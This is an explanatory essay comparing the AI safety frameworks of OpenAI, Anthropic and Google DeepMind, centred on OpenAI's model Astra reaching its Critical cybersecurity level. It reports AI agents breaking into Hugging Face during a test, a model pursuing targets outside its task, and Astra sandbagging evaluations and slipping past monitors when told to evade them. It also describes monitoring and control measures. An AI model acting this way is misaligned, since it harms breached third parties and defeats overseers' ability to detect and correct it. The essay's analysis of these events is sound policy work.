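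### Open models and the value of a lead

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run and alter it. Zuckerberg defended this practice in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He argued that outsiders can examine open models and fix their faults, and that widespread access lets large institutions with more computing power defend themselves against smaller attackers. He thought that keeping models closed would deprive universities and start-ups of them without keeping them from China, because spies could steal them. But in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

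Closed models do leak. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April as too dangerous for the public, a group on the chat service Discord got access on the first day, according to Freedom Bunker. Secrecy also makes it hard to check a company's claims. In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR considered informative.

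Yet publishing a model's weights reveals less than publishing a program's source code. A programmer can read source code and find mistakes in it, but weights are a vast table of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. A company can also correct a model on its own servers or cut off a customer who misuses it, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, and users can train those copies to stop refusing requests.

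When closed models are ahead of open ones, defenders have time to prepare. In early December, US security agencies and eight large technology companies responded to advances in code-breaking by urging a rapid move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. thezvi comments in *AI #197* that unexpected abilities like these could have terrifying consequences if American closed models did not have a large lead. If the best open model is six months behind, banks and hospitals have about six months to update their systems before anyone can download the same ability. With only two months, most would probably not finish in time.

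A small gap therefore supports part of Zuckerberg's case, because restricting access gains little time. It also makes openness more dangerous when a new ability favours attackers, since everyone will soon have it. Pacing would make the problem worse if it slowed closed American models while Chinese companies kept publishing theirs. Those companies released new flagship weights nearly every month in 2026, and American firms had come to depend on these models so heavily that a congressional report in November urged the United States to build its own open models. That would make American firms less dependent, but Chinese laboratories could download the American models too.

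## How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works, and what happened when a model reached its top level

Whether a company publishes a model's weights or keeps them on its own servers, it has to judge beforehand how dangerous the model is. The largest developers have written safety frameworks for making that judgement. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had reached the framework's highest level, so outsiders can now compare the company's rules with its actions.

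Under a safety framework, a developer decides in advance how it will respond to a model's risks. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advises developers to set risk thresholds beforehand, commit to specific protections at each one, and be prepared to pause if those protections are missing. A company that waited until a model was finished would have the most reason to call a danger acceptable, because its launch date would be approaching and rivals would be close behind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as one of the features that developers' policies share.

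### From threat model to decision

OpenAI published the second version of its framework in April 2025. Its rules on biological weapons show how the steps connect:

1. Threat model: staff describe how severe harm could come about. Here a novice uses a model to make a known pathogen.
2. Capability threshold: they describe the ability that would make this significantly more likely. Here it is meaningful uplift for that novice.
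3. Evaluation: they test whether the model has that ability, for instance whether it can give useful advice on laboratory problems.
4. Safeguards: if the model has the ability, they add protections such as refusals and monitoring, and test how well these work.
5. Decision: the company's leaders release the model, ask for more protection or hold it back.

Most of the evaluations are automated tests, each with a preset score that counts as a warning. OpenAI prefers these because it now releases models too often to run a long study of each. If the results are unclear, it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The Decoder noted that the new version of the framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then the company's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped it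 strike "a good balance".

Testers try to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, using a version that rarely refuses and the best available software around it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the same model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed critique, objects that a company needs an upper bound before it can call a model safe, and recommends a safety buffer. Suppose the warning score is 60%, a model scores 52%, and better software usually adds ten points within a year. Without a buffer, the model passes, although users will probably raise its score above 60% while it is still on sale.

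### What OpenAI tracks

Frameworks of this kind cover only selected dangers, as Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report series by an industry body, explains. OpenAI makes an ability a Tracked Category, which it tests for in every release the framework covers, if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
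- Measurable: tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would reach OpenAI's cut-off for severe harm.
- Net new: the same people could not have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent it from following.

Three areas meet all of these criteria, and each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

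| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction |
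| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

The consequences of reaching the High level depend on the area. OpenAI requires tighter security in every area, and for biology and cybersecurity it also requires protection against misuse before release. The rules in the table of thresholds require protection against a misaligned model only for cybersecurity, and only when OpenAI deploys the model on a large scale inside the company. A model that reached High in self-improvement alone would therefore need tighter security but neither kind of protection, even though it would be helping to build its successors.

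If a model reaches the Critical level in any risk category, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 it had not specified any.

Five more abilities are Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without giving them thresholds of this kind:

- acting for a long time without human direction;
- sandbagging, which means performing differently in tests than in real use;
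- surviving, copying itself and gathering resources on its own;
- undermining the safeguards around it;
- helping people make nuclear or radiological weapons.

Some of these are hard to measure. Much of the knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon is classified, so a company can't study that risk fully by itself. Others do no direct damage but could make the rest of the framework useless. Once a model can sandbag, for example, a low score on a biology test no longer shows that it lacks the ability being tested. OpenAI lists only "potential" responses to these abilities, such as assuming the worst about a sandbagging model's true score.

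### Why persuasion dropped out

The 2023 version also covered persuasion, the ability to change what people believe. OpenAI removed it, saying its risks do not fit the definition of severe harm and often need society-wide remedies. The company said it would deal with political manipulation through its rules for users and by investigating influence operations.

The change drew criticism, partly because it matched a wider trend. Fortune (2025) reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about a draft EU code of practice that made tests for disinformation risks voluntary. It also reported that persuasive chatbots are not necessarily dangerous, since Cornell and MIT researchers had found that talking to one could lead people to question conspiracy theories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* harshly criticizes most of the new version but agrees with this removal.

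OpenAI's reasoning for removing persuasion is consistent with its five criteria, since influence over an election is hard to measure in advance and rarely kills thousands of people. But a manipulated election could be impossible to undo, and no level of persuasive ability can now trigger a halt under the framework by itself. In May 2026 OpenAI published a companion document for regulators in California and the EU, which it said covers "harmful manipulation" as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

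### When safeguards are good enough

Once a model reaches High, staff write a Safeguards Report that matches each route to harm with the protections against it. OpenAI can argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For the risk that the model itself is misaligned, OpenAI can argue, for instance, that the model reliably follows human values or instructions, that people and other AI systems would detect and stop a harmful action, or that the model lacks the access it would need to do damage.

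One such argument may be enough for each route, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this the weakest part of the framework. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that could apply to any dangerous ability and does not state how sure anyone must be. The biology threshold also does not specify whether a model must help one novice in ten thousand or nearly all of them. The critique further argues that tests of behaviour may not establish good values, since a model might take a catastrophic action too rarely for it to appear in testing.

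OpenAI gave no figures for the High level, although it expected its models to reach that level soon. Its defenders could reply that nobody knew in 2025 which protections would work against models that did not exist yet. That uncertainty is a reason to revise a standard often, and the framework calls for a review at least once a year, but it does not explain why OpenAI left out the figures.

A rival's release can also lead OpenAI to lower its requirements. Suppose another company released a model that helped novices make pathogens, with no safeguards at all. Attackers would use that model, and OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent little harm. The framework covers such cases in its clause on marginal risk, meaning the risk that one more model adds. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall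 risk. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and share information to back that up.

Fortune reported criticism of this clause too. The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's is weak, because a company can meet it while lowering its own almost as far as a careless competitor has. The critique of the framework nevertheless approves of the clause, arguing that a company allowed to lower its safeguards openly has less reason to hide that they are inadequate.

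### Who decides

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms that it can renew, and can make decisions without consulting the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision. Under these rules, only the board could stop the chief executive from releasing a model whose safeguards the group had found inadequate.

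Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and report suspected violations. Third parties test a model or its safeguards only when OpenAI thinks outside testing is warranted and suitable testers are available. The 2023 version promised independent audits of OpenAI's evaluations, but according to the critique, OpenAI ignored that promise.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's models improved at hacking too quickly for a yearly review to keep up. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that their score on capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and about seven months later Astra reached Critical.

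OpenAI first warned the public on 7 August, the day after it concluded that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

OpenAI also had another reason to slow down. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because, by Pachocki's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both the breach and Astra as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment.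 This leaves unclear how much the framework would have slowed OpenAI without the breach.

In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. That is a substantial amount, though less than a fifth of OpenAI's total computing.

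On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had a perfect score on a public test of building attacks from known software flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and also discovered two unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it found more unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and combined them into working attacks.

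The threshold refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of every severity, which is more than these published examples show. OpenAI said it based the designation on its whole investigation, and the framework allows such judgement. The thresholds are vague, and OpenAI interpreted them cautiously here, since a company that wanted to avoid the designation could have argued that two or three systems are not many.

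### The evidence for releasing it

Two days later OpenAI released Astra, saying its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which use tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

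Real attempts are not independent, and refusals are only one layer of protection. Separate classifiers screen for abuse, OpenAI can act against accounts it detects, and the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky. The refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of how often an attacker would succeed against the whole system. OpenAI also never stated what rate would have been too low for release, so outsiders cannot tell how narrowly 91.5% passed.

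OpenAI built a test for misalignment, based on the Hugging Face breach, that included tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks.

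But Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over the reasoning it writes down and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected, and it sometimes got past the monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall.

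Astra may be both less inclined to misbehave and better at hiding it. If so, the decision to release it depends more on OpenAI's judgement of its inclinations. Version 2 proposes that when a model with High or Critical abilities can undermine safeguards, the case for those safeguards should still hold. OpenAI released Astra with monitoring that, according to the company's own findings, such a model might evade.

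### What stopped and what continued

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow down development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, "as required" by the framework. The framework's actual instruction for a Critical model is to halt development. OpenAI's own posts give the following picture:

| Date in 2026 | Stopped or restricted | Continued or restarted |
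|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access; for two weeks, certain frontier training, including some of Astra's | Individual projects, as each met new controls |
| 7 August | Work with Astra below the new security requirements | Work with Astra that met them |
| 18 August | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning; a significant number of other projects | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
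| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run |
| 3 September | The most advanced cyber abilities, for most users | General release of Astra |

OpenAI therefore never halted development entirely, and it had restarted the large run four days before it formally called Astra Critical.

OpenAI can defend this under its own rules. Until 1 September, it had not determined that Astra was Critical. Version 2 requires extra safeguards during development for models that are only forecast to reach that level, and OpenAI added them. The instruction to halt also lasts only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, and it doesn't require the company to publish them. OpenAI could say that it had specified them internally by the time it restarted the run.

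A complete halt might even have made Astra less safe. Developers use some of the same methods to make a model more capable and to train it to refuse harmful requests and respect limits, so stopping all training would have stopped this safety training too. OpenAI says it moved safety and alignment projects to the new secure systems first. A better rule would have specified which kinds of training could continue.

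The defence is weaker on the missing standard. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it published no such update before releasing Astra. The nearest thing to a Critical standard is a passage in the 1 September announcement, which requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model against well-protected systems, and to rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These requirements have no pass marks. OpenAI also published them on the same day as its conclusion that Astra's safeguards were good enough, so outsiders had no earlier standard for judging that conclusion.

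Still, the framework seems to have had some effect. It gave OpenAI a category for Astra, and the company announced within a day that the model might belong in it. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. The August record suggests that a framework can make a company disclose a danger and delay some of its work, but it gives less reason to expect that a company will stop when its own framework requires it.

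### What applies now

On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the text dated from 2023. The company wanted rules that covered release and also training, which version 2 covers in the least detail.

By early December OpenAI had apparently not published the new version, so Version 2 remains the published framework. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, and on 10 November the newest entries on its *Safety* page concerned a system for stopping AI workloads and a cybersecurity model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document for regulators, applies alongside Version 2 and may define catastrophic risk differently because it follows the wording of the laws.

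OpenAI has meanwhile added practices that go beyond version 2, including the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. A threshold system mainly requires a company to act when tests show that a model is dangerous, while a safety case requires it to show that continuing is acceptable even if no test has found danger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a future goal because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

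The most complete account of current practice is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. It divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next:

- Research: the model trains and undergoes tests in isolated systems with no live internet access. Because OpenAI cannot yet rely on the model's alignment, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.
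- Internal deployment: employees use the model for practical work, which can give it access to the internet, company messages and code. OpenAI monitors every internal use that involves tools and depends more on alignment and on limits built into the surrounding system.
- External deployment: customers get the model, with monitoring similar to the kind OpenAI uses internally.

Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also stop a research job by hand. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that this control cuts off further output within 35 seconds of the command, and that OpenAI built it into the systems that run the models so that it does not depend on each research team's own off switch. Stopping within 35 seconds helps little if the alert still takes 30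 minutes, so the automatic stop matters more for fast-moving failures.

These rules deal with the stage at which the Hugging Face breach happened. They are looser than version 2 about review, because OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas version 2 has the group review every release the framework covers. OpenAI has since paused training again and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Four outside organisations now have assessors inside the company, but they can't read its internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

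On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed monitorability as the first test for the whole industry. Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, and OpenAI has not said how much worse a model would have to be to fail.

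## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers set their thresholds

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical level, but OpenAI interpreted that requirement loosely when Astra reached that level. Anthropic no longer has a comparable rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) once committed the company to pausing whenever safeguards fell behind a model's abilities, but since February 2026 it has required a delay only under certain competitive conditions. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

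### Anthropic's four thresholds

The policy names four developments that call for stronger protection:

- Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: a model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- Novel chemical or biological weapons: a well-funded team could use a model to design and deploy a new weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19, without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need.
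- Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge, so that sabotage by these systems could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated R&D: AI systems fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research.

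The threshold for misaligned systems depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. Suppose a company lets a model review the code that trains its successor, and later also lets it write up the safety tests. The model's abilities haven't changed, but it could now influence both the next model and the evidence about it. Under its framework, OpenAI studies most of the related abilities but doesn't set thresholds for them.

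None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI rated Astra Critical. But Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, so it sometimes acts on dangers its thresholds don't cover.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take whatever other companies do, and a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, which include classifiers that screen both requests and answers, to more kinds of request. It also plans to brief policymakers on the most worrying routes to such a weapon. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get round the safeguards or misuse stolen weights. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research institute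 RAND.

Anthropic says of its safety recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", so it could cross a threshold, do everything it had planned, and still fall short of what it thinks safety requires. It expects to meet the industry standard for non-novel weapons anyway, but for automated research its plans could fall well short of the recommendations. Those recommendations cover malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive, and assume that AI systems might have tampered with the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

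In its recommendations, Anthropic asks for convincing arguments instead of listing required controls, because it thinks nobody can yet specify the right controls for future models. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument, and says that third parties should ideally judge which arguments are adequate.

### What counts as doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic considers the automated R&D threshold crossed if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

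Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year, and better methods make that computing three times as efficient, which gives a ninefold "effective scale-up". Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold scale-up in one year. An 18-fold scale-up would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate, because progress of this kind multiplies instead of adding. In general, if S is the year's scale-up, the rate relative to the baseline is ln S / ln 9. For a 27-fold scale-up, this is exactly 1.5.

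Making researchers twice as productive would not by itself double the rate of progress, because researchers who wrote code twice as fast would still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

The doubled rate must also pass two comparisons, with the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its historical rate without AI tools, but the tools brought it back to normal. AI would have doubled the rate, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic settled this point in July, reasoning that the trend might then just be continuing instead of speeding up. That is sensible if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, but the warning could come late if AI were already doing half the work and a new supply of chips then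 removed whatever had been slowing everything else.

Anthropic had already clarified the definition in April, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### How the promise to pause ended

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, sorted protections into AI Safety Levels. If a model became more capable, Anthropic had to introduce the next level's protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

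Anthropic relaxed some details of its policy over the next two years. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six and dropped a fixed safety margin for its tests. It had just found that its latest evaluations were three days late and that some had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 protections, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those protections had to stop. The policy retained the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards until the rewrite of 24 February 2026.

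Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the announcement of the rewrite, gives three reasons:

- It is hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
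- Governments had not acted as Anthropic hoped. It had expected its thresholds to persuade others of the danger, but US federal policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company may be unable to provide the strongest protections. RAND describes its highest level of security, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic said that defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet would have undermined the point of having them.

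Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The world might then be more dangerous than if no one had paused. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

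The argument against pausing alone is strongest when a pause would not lead anyone else to stop. It is weaker if a pause would put pressure on rivals or give a government a reason to intervene, which the thresholds were originally meant in part to do. The argument also assumes that a company continuing under pressure would remain more careful than the rivals it was trying to keep up with.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, defended the company's move away from "hard commitments". He expected the move to upset some people, and acknowledged that the old policy had easily given the impression that Anthropic could not back out of its commitments. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not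 make similar ones.

That warning partly answers the charge that Anthropic broke a promise. Anyone who read the whole policy could have known that the pledge was conditional, and Anthropic changed it publicly, with reasons, before reaching the levels it thought it could not meet. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close and a pause would be expensive. Competition among AI companies was easy to foresee in 2023, and many people would reasonably have understood the pledge as a promise to pause anyway. Anthropic followed its amendment procedure but removed the protection those people thought they had.

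### When Anthropic would still wait

An appendix to the policy still requires a delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated R&D threshold.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It no longer has to delay if it stops believing it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it must delay until its overall protection at least matches theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to adopt any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own, if it can do so at similar cost, but it need not delay for this.

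These duties don't cover the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals have highly capable models within two months of one another, and one rival has poor safeguards. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait, because it has no clear lead and not every rival is careful. This follows from the collective-action argument, but it means one careless competitor can release Anthropic from its duty to delay.

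Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause voluntarily whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and version 3.4 adds that it would "strongly consider" one even outside the listed situations. Its decision to postpone pretraining from November to January seems to be an example, since neither listed situation clearly applied. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

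On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei publicly promised that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will stay under human control (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Unlike his promise, the company's written policy makes an exception for careless rivals, and employees or outside reviewers can check the company's conduct only against what the policy requires.

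### The roadmap, Risk Reports and outside review

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These goals are public targets rather than hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it has failed to reach them.

Some of Anthropic's goals are easier to check than others. In April it marked as complete a goal to launch ambitious security research projects, which shows only that the projects had begun, and replaced it with more detailed goals. Another goal was to find ways past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it completed this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, using an automated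 system whose results it compared with those of bounties run between April and September. This was a demanding comparison with real opponents, but Anthropic judged the results itself.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all public models and the most worrying internal ones, whereas a system card covers a single model. The report must explain why the models' benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the danger that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve.

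Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and redacts so much that readers could not judge its conclusions for themselves. The trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers see almost the whole report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their disagreements. At least 200 employees must also receive the complete text. The main weakness is that Anthropic largely controls when a review is compulsory, because it decides whether a model is highly capable and usually whether a report is heavily redacted.

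### What Anthropic concluded in 2026

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1, the threshold for non-novel weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It rated the risk from misalignment as low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how the company reaches such a rating. It focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, and divides the argument into eight claims. Anthropic considers it unlikely that the models have strong covert capabilities. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and thinks it "very unlikely" that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

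The conclusion therefore depends more on the models behaving well than on the safeguards stopping a badly misaligned one. For illustration, if severe misalignment is "very unlikely" (say 2%) and the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to contain it (say 60%), the chance of uncontained severe misalignment is 0.8%. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. It also had Claude review the assessment, which might catch errors but is weak evidence about the model's own loyalty.

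The finding on automated research was much closer. The August report said the signs pointed to a less than twofold acceleration. METR, the outside evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In the policy's example, that would be a scale-up of about 76-fold, where 81-fold counts as doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then, though METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in November that it looked to have done so, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential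 RSI in 2027*.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner, who compared the drafts, found no separate announcement from the company. In the October draft, Anthropic had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and in the third draft it reported that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. It did not think that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, met the threshold.

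Developers' use of forecasts makes sense, because benchmark scores are available only after the research that produced them. But outsiders can't check the forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said full disclosure would be commercially harmful and might show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

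It is also unclear what the determination requires. Outside review becomes mandatory once a particular model is highly capable, but Anthropic has said only that it expects future models to bring the doubling. The duty to delay can apply earlier, to a model Anthropic is about to develop, but only if the company is clearly ahead or all its rivals have strong safeguards. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications".

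### Google DeepMind's critical levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its third version from September 2025, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could create a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. The misuse levels cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also cover harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier.

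The company tests models regularly and sets alert thresholds below the critical levels so that staff have time to respond. For example, if a critical level corresponds to solving nearly all of a set of realistic hacking tasks, the alert threshold might be solving half of them. A model that solved 55% would not have reached the critical level, but staff would have to study it more closely and prepare safeguards. Critics found this kind of buffer missing from OpenAI's framework, but a buffer is less useful if the next model jumps from below the alert threshold to above the critical level.

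Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, Google DeepMind writes a safety case, and a governance body inside the company decides whether the case is adequate. The company also reviews large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. It sets separate thresholds for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and one that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at a comparable cost, while Anthropic covers both with one threshold.

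To assess misalignment risk under its framework, Google DeepMind checks whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company could not rule out the model undermining human control. One possible protection is automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning. Google DeepMind calls this part of the framework exploratory and expects that models will eventually need protections that researchers are still developing.

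### Meta, xAI and a Chinese laboratory

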